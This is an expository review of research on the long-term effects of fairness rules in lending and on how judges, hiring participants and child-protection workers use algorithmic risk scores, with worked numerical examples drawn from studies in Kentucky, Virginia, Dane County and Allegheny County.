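A bank that lends below its break-even rate expects to lose money on those loans, but it may gain later if the borrowers come back. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts Liu and colleagues' model by adding a second round of decisions about the same population. Lending to an applicant exactly at the break-even rate costs the bank nothing on average in the first round. If she repays, she returns as a safer customer, and if she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time, as it would have done anyway. A bank that gives some weight to fairness can therefore make more profit than one that gives it none.

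This result holds most easily for a rule that improves the worst-off group's position and never reduces lending to anyone. A rule that requires only equality may also make the bank refuse good customers in the better-off group, and the result then holds only if the gains from one group outweigh the losses from the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues found that a decision-maker who judges a policy by its accuracy can benefit when people become worse off, so the bank's gain does not prove that borrowers gained. If the bank counts every refusal of a reliable borrower as an error, a borrower with a mid-range score is hard to classify correctly. Once she has defaulted and her score has collapsed, she is easy to classify, and the bank's measured accuracy improves.

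*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines fairness as a limit on the gap between the groups' average scores. It reaches a similarly optimistic result, proving that policies that put score improvement first keep the lender's long-term cost of fairness low.

The evidence behind this line of work is narrower than the number of papers suggests. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that such studies commonly use semi-synthetic data, which in lending means real credit scores with assumed rules for how they change. Like Liu and colleagues and both of the other 2026 papers, it uses American FICO scores. It moves a borrower one step up the scale after repayment and one step down after default, so the break-even repayment rate is 50 percent instead of 67. A loan to someone with a 60 percent chance of repaying therefore helps on average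 under this rule but does harm if the break-even rate is 67 percent. Researchers could settle the question by tracking the scores of similar applicants whom a bank had accepted and refused.

### Who can afford to meet the standard

People also change what they submit once they know what a system rewards. American students pay for courses to prepare for the college entrance test, and borrowers open extra credit lines to raise their scores. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied what happens when such changes are harder for one group to make than for another.

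Suppose a college wants students who would score at least 60 on a test without coaching, but it sees only the scores after coaching. Richer applicants value a place enough to buy up to 20 extra points. Each point costs poorer applicants twice as much, so they will buy at most 10. The college must use one cut-off for everyone.

| Cut-off | Unqualified applicants it admits | Qualified applicants it refuses |
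|---|---|---|
| 70 | Richer, true score 50–59 | None |
| 75 | Richer, true score 55–59 | Poorer, true score 60–64 |
| 80 | None | Poorer, true score 60–69 |

A cut-off below 70 or above 80 would only add errors. With a cut-off between 70 and 80, every unqualified student admitted is richer and every qualified student rejected is poorer. Hu and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally when one group's costs are higher, even if the college knows exactly what coaching costs each group.

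Subsidies for coaching can leave applicants worse off. Suppose the college uses a cut-off of 70 and then halves the price of coaching for poorer applicants. Both groups can now add 20 points, so a cut-off of 80 separates qualified from unqualified applicants perfectly, and the college adopts it. A poorer applicant with a true score of 65 used to buy 5 points and now has to buy 15 at half price, which costs her 50% more. Richer applicants need 10 more points at the old price. No applicant is better off and many are worse off, while the college makes fewer mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that subsidies sometimes have this effect, and that in many such cases everybody, including the institution, would have preferred no coaching at all.

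Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measured the cost to qualified people. Their "social burden" is the average amount that someone who deserves to be accepted must spend to be accepted. Suppose qualified members of two groups all have a score of 50, and each extra point costs €10 in one group and €20 in the other. A cut-off of 58 costs them €80 and €160. If the institution raises the cut-off to 65 to guard against gaming, it costs them €150 and €300, so the gap grows from €80 to €150. In general,

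gap = (κ − 1) × burden on the group with lower costs,

where κ is the ratio of the two groups' costs, here 2.

The gap can widen even if raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone, because qualified members of one group may start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this in the 2003 credit data, where Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Under every assumption they tried about how hard it is to gain a point, a stricter threshold increased the extra burden on Black borrowers. They observed the difference in scores but did not measure how hard it is to raise one.

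Some real policies have had similar effects. Milli and colleagues cite a study of American universities that let academics of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year for family reasons. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates then grew. The suggested explanation is that women did more of the childcare, while men could do more research during the extra year.

Both models assume that people know the rule and respond to it optimally, which Milli and colleagues themselves consider unlikely. Hu and colleagues also treat the changes people make as pure gaming. But a borrower who raises her score by paying off debt may become more likely to repay, and a stricter standard then has a benefit that their model leaves out. The assumption that adapting to a rule is harder for some people than for others is more plausible, and the welfare office's demand for a year of payslips is one example.

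### Changing the penalty instead of the threshold

The institutions in these models mostly try to get better results by changing their decision rules. Zhang and Hosoi also allow a policymaker to change what happens after the decision. In their mortgage model, each applicant has some probability of paying on time. An accepted applicant who pays on time gains k points of probability, and one who pays late loses c × k points, so c measures how severe the penalty is compared with the reward. Refused applicants stay where they are. A loan helps someone on average if her probability of paying is above

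c/(1 + c),

which is two thirds when c = 2, the same as in Liu and colleagues' simulations.

In this example, k is 3 percentage points. In the better-off group, half of the applicants have a 90 percent chance of paying on time and half have a 60 percent chance. In the worse-off group, a fifth have a 90 percent chance and the rest have a 60 percent chance. The lender accepts everyone whom a loan helps on average. The table shows how each group's average chance of paying on time changes after one round, in percentage points.

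| Loss after a late payment | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points for everyone | +1.05 | +0.42 | +0.63 |
| 3 points for everyone | +1.50 | +0.96 | +0.54 |
| 1.5 points for everyone | +1.88 | +1.47 | +0.41 |
| 6 points for the better-off group, 1.5 for the worse-off | +1.05 | +1.47 | −0.42 |

In the first row, raising the threshold would only reduce the gains. Lowering it to 60 percent would bring in applicants whose prospects get worse on average. The gap widens because more members of the better-off group benefit from a loan.

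Zhang and Hosoi state that no single threshold for both groups will narrow the gap while nobody's chance of repaying has reached 0 or 100 percent. However, a threshold can narrow the gap if it is so low that loans do harm. Suppose everyone in the better-off group has a 40 percent chance of repaying, everyone in the worse-off group has a 20 percent chance, and the lender accepts anyone above 30 percent. With c = 2, the loans leave the better-off group worse off and the gap narrows. This levelling down fits their broader conclusion that a threshold can close the gap only by holding back the better-off group.

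A milder penalty for everyone helps both groups, but as the table shows, the gap can keep widening at first. It closes only if the better-off group reaches the 100 percent ceiling and the other group catches up. In Zhang and Hosoi's mortgage simulation, this happened without intervention when the penalty was smaller than the reward. When the penalty is larger, more borrowers fall below the threshold and stay there, because the lender never gives them another loan.

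Zhang and Hosoi then compared three policies for a policymaker who values both equality and total gains: a new threshold, a milder penalty for everyone and a milder penalty for the worse-off group alone. The more weight they gave to equality, the more often the best policy was to change only the threshold, because levelling down, or making the better-off group worse off, is an easy way to produce equality. When they gave more weight to total gains, helping the worse-off group was best more often.

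Zhang and Hosoi drew the starting figures for their mortgage simulation from two datasets. They trained a model on the repayment records of Massachusetts mortgages from 2017, then used it to predict late payment among people who applied for mortgages in 2021. Predicted repayment was higher for white than for Black applicants across the whole distribution. The model used only four facts about each loan, including its size and the borrower's debt relative to income, and Zhang and Hosoi consider it illustrative. They simulated the next 20 rounds.

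Governments and lenders can reduce the penalty. A credit bureau could take fewer points off for a single late payment, and lenders can let borrowers postpone payments in a crisis. Zhang and Hosoi report that when American lenders did this during the COVID-19 pandemic, low-income and minority borrowers made up a large share of those who postponed payments, and the programmes reduced inequality. A measure open to everyone can thus work partly like one aimed at the worse-off group.

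Other models differ in how much the decision rule can achieve. Zhang and Hosoi cite simulations by Cruz Cortés and colleagues in which structural changes also often worked better than fairness constraints. They also cite a loan model by Williams and Kolter that uses a slightly different rule for how a loan changes someone's prospects. In that model, an unconstrained lender may increase inequality, while a lender under a fairness constraint can sometimes bring the groups together.

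## Controlled experiments on how people use scores

In most courts and offices, an official looks at the score and then decides, so the score's effect on people depends partly on the official. Comparing courts that use scores with courts that don't measures this effect poorly, because the courts also differ in other ways. Experimenters instead randomly assign participants to two groups, give both groups the same cases, and show the score to only one. Any difference between the groups' answers is then due to the score or to chance.

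### The same 500 defendants, with and without a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, first built a risk score like those used in American courts. They used records of 47,141 felony defendants released before trial, 29.8 percent of whom then missed a court date or were arrested again. Their model predicted this outcome from age, type of offence, and past arrests, convictions and missed court dates, but not race or sex. It was well calibrated and about as accurate as commercial tools.

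They then recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, drawn from a pool of 500, and estimated each one's risk in steps of 10 percentage points. The profiles gave race and sex, since judges see these too. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the model's estimate. Altogether they made 13,850 predictions, and they earned a bonus of up to $2 under the rule

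reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a defendant who broke the terms of release and 0 for one who did not. Under this rule, people earn most on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Green and Chen defined the score's influence on the predictions about a defendant as

I = (t − c)/(r − c).

c is the average estimate from participants who did not see the score, t is the average from those who did, and r is the score itself. I is 0 if people ignored the score and 1 if they adopted it. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30 percent, the score is 40 percent, and people who see it say 36 percent. The influence is 6/10, or 0.6, close to the average of 0.61 that Green and Chen found. They left out 112 defendants for whom r and c were almost equal, because the fraction is unreliable in those cases.

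When the score was lower than people's own estimates, it had nearly the same influence for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 25.9 percent greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). In the example, the estimate would rise from 30 percent to 36.8 percent for a Black defendant and to 35.4 percent for a white one.

The second measure takes the score as the starting point and counts how often participants departed from it.

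| Participant's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same as the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Participants were 36.4 percent more likely to go above the score for a Black defendant than for a white one. These relative figures make the effect sound larger than it was. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, seeing it raised those estimates by 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white ones, a difference of 1.3 points. The gap in influence was also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.25.

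The score made people more accurate. If an estimate above the halfway mark counts as a prediction of trouble, their false positive rate fell from 17.7 percent without the score to 14.8 percent with it, and the relative drop was similar for Black and white defendants. But the model's own rate was 10.1 percent, so people lost much of its advantage by adjusting the score. Even with the score, their false positive rate was 18.3 percent for Black defendants and 9.0 percent for white defendants.

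### Why a calibrated score can lead to unequal decisions

Even when a score is calibrated, the people who read it may treat Black and white defendants differently. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all score 40 percent, and 40 in each group would break the terms of release. A judge detains anyone whose risk she estimates at 50 percent or more. If she sets her estimates above the score as often as the participants did for each group, she will detain 30 of the Black defendants and 22 of the white ones, although both groups have the same scores and the same true risk.

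A judge could produce this result without reacting to race. Once Green and Chen accounted for the other facts in the profiles, race had no significant association with departures from the score. Participants tended to go higher for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which Black defendants had more of on average. The score already included those facts, so participants counted them twice. However, race was still associated with the influence measure after similar adjustments. Hiding a defendant's race from the judge would therefore remove only part of the difference.

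The participants were poor at overriding bad risk scores, though defenders of the scores often reply that judges can do this. The more confident participants were, the worse they predicted, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their cases. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a follow-up by Green and Chen on bail and lending, tested several ways of presenting the score. Almost every version improved accuracy, but racial bias in how people used the score persisted in all of them.

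### Better predictions and a different weighing of risk

A judge deciding bail has to weigh the risk a defendant poses against what jail would do to the defendant's liberty, job and family. A risk score might change how much weight the judge gives to risk, as well as how risky the defendant appears. Green and Chen (2021) tried to separate these two effects in an experiment with 2,140 online participants, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

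In Green and Chen's experiment, about half the participants dealt with bail and the rest with government loans for home improvements. Within each setting, Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to see a score or not, and to either estimate risks or make decisions. They gave the two tasks to different people because asking for an estimate would itself draw attention to risk. They then used the average estimate for each defendant to approximate what the people making decisions believed.

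In the bail setting, the score improved predictions slightly, from 0.72 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also made decisions depend more on perceived risk. Each ten-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. When people thought a defendant's risk was 30 percent, the score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points. When they thought it was 60 percent, the score raised that chance by 8.7 points.

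This shift helped white defendants more, because people judged white defendants to be less risky on average. Their average chance of detention fell from 38.7 to 35.9 percent, while that of Black defendants fell from 47.7 to 45.5 percent. Green and Chen report that the overall racial gap grew by 1.6 percentage points, from 8.8 to 10.4, though these averages imply an increase of only 0.6. They also simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only people's predictions, and found by comparison that the change in how people weighed risk added 1.9 points to the gap. Both groups were detained less often than before, so judging this score requires deciding whether the lower rates or the wider gap matters more.

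The method may exaggerate how much a score changes the weight people give to risk. Without a score, people probably disagree more about a given defendant's risk, so the average estimate is a less accurate measure of what any one decision-maker believed. That alone would make decisions in the group without the score seem less sensitive to risk.

The loan results are harder to explain this way. The score cut the average estimate of an applicant's risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, yet the rejection rate barely changed, going from 22.1 to 23.1 percent. According to the simulation, better predictions alone would have lowered the rejection rate to 14.9 percent, but participants also became more cautious, which offset the reduction. They did not appear to notice this change, since those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

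### Biased hiring recommendations

Green and Chen's participants worked with reasonably good models, but Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what people do with recommendations that openly favour one race. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring tasks for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each task, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. White men competed with Black, Asian or Hispanic men whose work histories other people had rated as about equally good. The résumés signalled race through the candidates' names and their memberships of student and heritage groups.

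Participants completed some tasks without advice, either first or last. In the other tasks, the advice was even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated all the advice. They based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, which had favoured white men over Black men about 83 percent of the time. The severely biased advice always recommended one race for a given type of job. The researchers also reversed the biases, so some participants saw advice that favoured the groups that stereotypes disfavour.

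Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90 percent of the time, whichever group it was. Under some conditions, they did so even when they thought the advice was poor or unimportant. The study therefore gives employers good reason to doubt that human review alone will remove a model's bias.

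Because the candidates were equally qualified, the effect of the advice was easy to isolate, but participants could also follow it without passing over a better candidate. Recruiters may resist the advice more when one candidate is clearly better. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree on whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias. They also found that having participants take a timed test of unconscious associations before the task helped modestly, increasing selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by 13 percent.

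### The trial in Dane County

Researchers ran the same kind of comparison in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people at higher risk of violence. It uses age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. At an arrested person's first hearing, a court commissioner chooses between cash bail, which the person must pay to leave jail, and a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return.

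Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the trial worked. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the commissioner received a printout of the PSA only if the number was even. The first year produced 1,891 cases, counting each person once. Their counts give the following rates of cash bail:

| | Cases | Cash bail without the PSA | Cash bail with the PSA |
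|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 154 | 21% | 8% |
| White women | 246 | 21% | 21% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 29% | 30% |
| White men | 757 | 24% | 27% |
| Everyone | 1,891 | 25% | 26% |

The PSA had little effect overall. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences, but they saw some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes. In the table, the gap between men and women grows from about 5 to 12 points. But chance could account for a change of up to 9 points in either direction, and the fall among non-white women is based on 17 cases of cash bail without the PSA and 6 with it.

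*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the first year's cases. Decisions matched the recommendation 70 percent of the time when the commissioner could not see it and 75.5 percent when she could. The recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions, either overall or for any group by race or sex. Automatically following the PSA would have meant more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people. Discretion in this court therefore tended to protect the group that Green and Chen's participants treated more harshly. When the researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, it was also harsher than the commissioners.

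*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the full trial, which ran for two and a half years. Commissioners' decisions moved towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest rating for new crime, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58 to 45 percent. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. The final report's summary does not mention the difference between men and women.

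Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The ratings did not separate risky from safe people well in Dane County, and bail may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented few crimes through bail decisions.

A related trial in four Utah counties suggests that whether a score makes judges harsher or more lenient depends on local practice. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges were usually harsher than the PSA. In 52.7 percent of all cases without the score, a judge demanded cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. With the score, the figure was 46.1 percent. In Utah, greater agreement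 with the PSA mostly meant that more people were released without cash bail.

### Comparing the laboratory with the courtroom

An online experiment can show that people use scores in a certain way and help explain why, but it is a poor guide to how strong the effect is in court. Green and Chen's first participants spent about 20 minutes on the task, with a few dollars at stake and no lawyer arguing with them. Judges know more and may trust a score less. In a survey that Green and Chen cite, fewer than a tenth of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. But a judge also sees a defendant's face and name, which could make race more influential than it is when participants only read it in a profile.

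Experience does not guarantee unbiased decisions. Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges passed sentence in hypothetical cases. Showing them a risk score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. In the hiring study, participants' previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Both results make it harder to dismiss the laboratory findings as amateurs' mistakes, although the judges' sentences, like the laboratory participants' decisions, had no real consequences.

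In both the trials and the laboratory experiments, people followed scores only in part. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre 2026), a review of this research, likewise concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The results appear to differ on race, because the racial gap grew in the bail experiment but not in Dane County. However, the Dane County trial's first year had too few cases to detect a change as small as the experiment's, which was less than 2 points. With 1,891 cases, chance alone can move the estimated change in the gap by about 8 points either way. If cases kept arriving at the same rate, the full trial would still have had a margin of about 5 points.

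The same commissioners decided cases both with and without the printout, so they may have applied what they learned from it to cases without it, which would hide part of its effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the assignment of cases to judges can distort such estimates. The trial is good evidence against a large increase in racial inequality in that county. To detect an increase of one or two points, researchers need far more cases, such as those in the records of a whole state like Kentucky or Virginia.

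## Natural experiments in courts and child protection

State and large-county records cover far more cases than the Dane County trial, but nobody assigned those cases at random. Researchers therefore rely on natural experiments, such as a new law that changed how officials used scores in only some cases.

One of the best-known natural experiments took place in Kentucky, which has scored defendants before trial since 1976. From March 2011, a court officer added up points from 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant already had a case pending (7 points), and then phoned a judge. The judge heard the charges and could also hear the defendant's risk level, which was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). A few minutes later, the judge decided whether the defendant had to pay money to leave jail. As an example of the stakes, *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man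 who could not pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

In June 2011, a new law advised judges to set "lenient bail", which requires no payment, for everyone with a low or moderate score. It gave no advice about high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. Judges could reject the advice by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been setting lenient bail in only 32 percent, so the legislators were asking for much more leniency. A cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched existing practice.

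### Comparing two changes

Lenient bail did become more common after June 2011, but the law was not the only possible cause. Judges might, for example, have been reacting to crowded jails. The economist Alex Albright addressed this problem in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a working paper that exists in several versions. Albright used high-risk defendants as a comparison group, since the law gave no advice about them. This design, called difference-in-differences, estimates

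effect = (change in the group with advice) − (change in the group without it).

Suppose, with invented figures, that lenient bail rises from 31 to 48 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants, for whom judges receive advice, and from 16 to 18 percent among high-risk defendants, for whom they don't. Lenient bail in the first group rose 17 points, but it would probably have risen 2 points without the advice, as it did in the second group, so the estimated effect is 15 points. Albright (2025) estimated an actual effect of about that size.

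The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the law. Albright saw no sign that they were diverging beforehand, but there were less than three months of comparable data before the law because Kentucky had altered its scoring formula in March 2011. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That could have changed which people came before a judge, so Albright excluded those offences.

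### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Defendants with 13 points are usually much like those with 14, but after June 2011 judges were advised to be lenient only with those who had 13. If decisions change abruptly between the two scores, gradual differences in risk probably don't explain the change. A study that measures such a jump is called a regression discontinuity study.

After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The advice was not the only difference, though. Judges heard the word "moderate" instead of "high", and people just below the cut-off were less likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law too, when the jump was 6.5 points. Albright therefore subtracted the earlier jump from the later one:

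12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the 6.2 percentage points might come from judges who had previously ignored it. To estimate how often judges had ignored it, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the advice is the same on both sides. The jump there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright put the effect of the advice between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges had set lenient bail for 16 percent of defendants with a risk score of 14, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent.

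That estimate applies only to people near the cut-off. The 15-point estimate covers everyone below the cut-off, but may include some of the effect of hearing the risk level.

### Why advice matters to a judge who knows the risk

The advice told most judges little about risk that they didn't already know. Albright's explanation is that it changed who would take the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, whereas nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In Albright's model, a judge demands money if

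chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of the blame.

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, a judge receives 10 units of criticism for each detention, and a fifth of released defendants misbehave. If the judge receives 40 units when a released defendant misbehaves, the expected criticism is 5 units for requiring money bail and 8 for release, so the judge requires money bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's advice, the 40 units might fall to 20. The expected criticism for release is then 4 units, so the judge releases the defendant. If the advice reduces the blame only to 30 units, the figure for release is 6, and the judge still requires money bail.

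### A racial gap between courts

An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), compared the law's effect by race in 142,089 cases. The rate of lenient bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The estimated difference is 8 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 15 points. Before the law, judges treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores much alike. Afterwards, white defendants with such scores were about 10 points more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with such scores.

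About three quarters of the gap disappeared when Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, so most of it came from differences between judges. Judges who saw a larger share of Black defendants responded less, by about 4 points for each 10-point difference in that share. More than half of Kentucky's counties have fewer than 5 percent Black defendants, while a handful have more than 30 percent.

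Two invented courts show how this creates a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants the same.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in lenient bail, both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural court | 95 | 5 | 20 points |
| City court | 60 | 40 | 5 points |
| Average rise across both courts | 14.2 points | 6.7 points | |

An investigator who checked each judge would find no unequal treatment. The gap arises because Black defendants mostly live where judges changed their practice less. It is structural because it comes from where people live and how the state divides its courts.

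Prejudice could still play a part. Judges might be harsher towards everyone in a county because many of its defendants are Black, or might expect voters there to be less forgiving. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that the advice may protect them less in racially mixed places. But counties with more Black defendants also tend to be less rural. When Albright accounted for this, the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was about as large but no longer statistically significant.

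The April 2025 version drops the racial comparison and uses race only as a control variable. Albright's current abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website does not mention race either. The racial finding therefore comes from a superseded draft and deserves less confidence than the effect of the advice. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law gives it some support, finding that judges with more white defendants became more lenient about release. Once she allowed for changes that differed between courts, no change in racial disparities remained.

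### Advice on sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson also studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. From July 2002, the state scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies if its guidelines recommended jail or prison and they had no violent convictions. It recommended a lighter alternative, such as probation, for roughly the lowest-risk quarter. Judges could follow either this recommendation or the ordinary guidelines, and both counted as compliance.

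*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019 draft) used both designs. In the regression discontinuity, people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The difference-in-differences compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the scores were introduced, and found no change in the overall use of incarceration. Both results are possible if judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones, so that the total stayed the same.

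If the scores had helped judges identify dangerous people, this reallocation should have reduced reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

Judges also departed from the advice in a consistent direction, favoring young defendants. Young people had higher scores because they reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges always followed the advice, the increase was 15 points. By using their discretion, judges therefore protected young people but gave up much of the crime reduction the designers could have hoped for, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending.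 Whether this was a mistake depends on whether a sentence should reflect blame as well as risk.

The abstract of the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), still reports that judges systematically departed from the advice, which suggests that they had other aims, and that the scores brought no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration. Following the advice strictly would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people.

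The draft had mixed results on race, which the published abstract does not mention. It found no statewide effect on racial disparities, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. In the simulation, strict adherence might have widened racial disparities slightly, but that result was not robust. The findings on age are firmer because they appear in both the draft and the published abstract.

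The draft also includes a result that supports Albright's explanation. Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the maximum sentence the guidelines allowed. Sentences nevertheless became shorter on average after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, as one explanation, that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency.

### Two comparisons in Allegheny County

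Since August 2016, child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The score is mainly a prediction of whether a court will remove a child from the home within two years, and it draws on the family's records with child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services. About half of the reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of residents are Black.

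Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, used data from the tool's first two years to compare the workers' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. If the county had followed the score automatically, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. From observations and interviews, the researchers concluded that workers had narrowed the gap by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the tool's limitations.

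The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the 20-point gap describes a hypothetical policy. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) instead compares decisions made with the tool to those made before it existed. The study applies a difference-in-differences design to 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to test whether the gap between Black and white families changed after the county adopted the tool.

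| | Gap before the tool (points) | Change with the tool (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, all reports | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Investigated, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Investigated, highest scores only | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Child removed within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 |

Other reforms in the same years could have caused some of this. State law requires an investigation of every abuse report, whatever its score, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared removals after neglect reports with removals after abuse reports. Relative to abuse reports, the gap in removals after neglect reports narrowed by 1.7 points, with a margin of error from about zero to 3.5 points.

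A tool can make workers' decisions more equal even when its own racial gap is larger than theirs. In an invented example of how this can happen, the tool flags 50 of 100 Black families and 30 of 100 white families.

| | Flagged families investigated (Black, white) | Other families investigated (Black, white) | Total (Black, white) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 50, 30 | 0, 0 | 50, 30 | 20 |
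| Workers before the tool | 35, 15 | 15, 21 | 50, 36 | 14 |
| Workers with the tool | 40, 24 | 10, 14 | 50, 38 | 12 |

Before the tool, these workers investigate 70 percent of the high-risk Black families and 50 percent of the high-risk white ones. With the tool, they investigate 80 percent of both, so they treat families with the same risk alike. The racial gap in their decisions is still smaller than the tool's because they don't always follow the flag. Random departures from the flag would also shrink the gap, so a gap smaller than the tool's is not in itself evidence of good judgment.

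Something similar seems to have happened in Allegheny County. When a report scores above 17 and involves a child aged 16 or under, the tool recommends an investigation by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report. The racial gap narrowed most among the reports with the highest scores. Differences between workers also shrank, including the difference between those with the largest racial gaps and the rest.

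Rittenhouse and colleagues also checked whether greater equality had made children less safe. They counted cases in which workers closed a report without investigating it and a child entered foster care within six months. The share of such cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white families and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. These results are encouraging, but foster care is an imperfect measure of harm, because the caseworkers and courts that decide on removals may be biased too.

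There are other reasons for caution. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply when the county introduced the tool but partly recovered later, although the improvement lasted among cases with the highest scores. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract and still work with the county, as they disclose. An earlier evaluation commissioned by the county also found that the tool had narrowed the gap in investigations, but according to Cheng and colleagues, the same evaluation found that racial differences in accuracy might have grown.

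### Why discretion helps in one place and harms in another

Discretion can only be judged against what the advice alone would have done. The studies allow that comparison for three gaps:

| | If officials always followed the advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: how much less often Black defendants got lenient bail | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Allegheny: how much more often workers investigated Black children | 20 points | 9 points |
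| Virginia: how much the score raised young defendants' risk of incarceration, relative to older ones | 15 points | 4 points |

Kentucky's law recommended the same lenient treatment for nearly everyone, so following it would have left only a small gap between groups. Judges widened that gap when they departed from the recommendations. In Allegheny County and Virginia, the recommendations differed greatly between groups, so officials had more inequality to remove.

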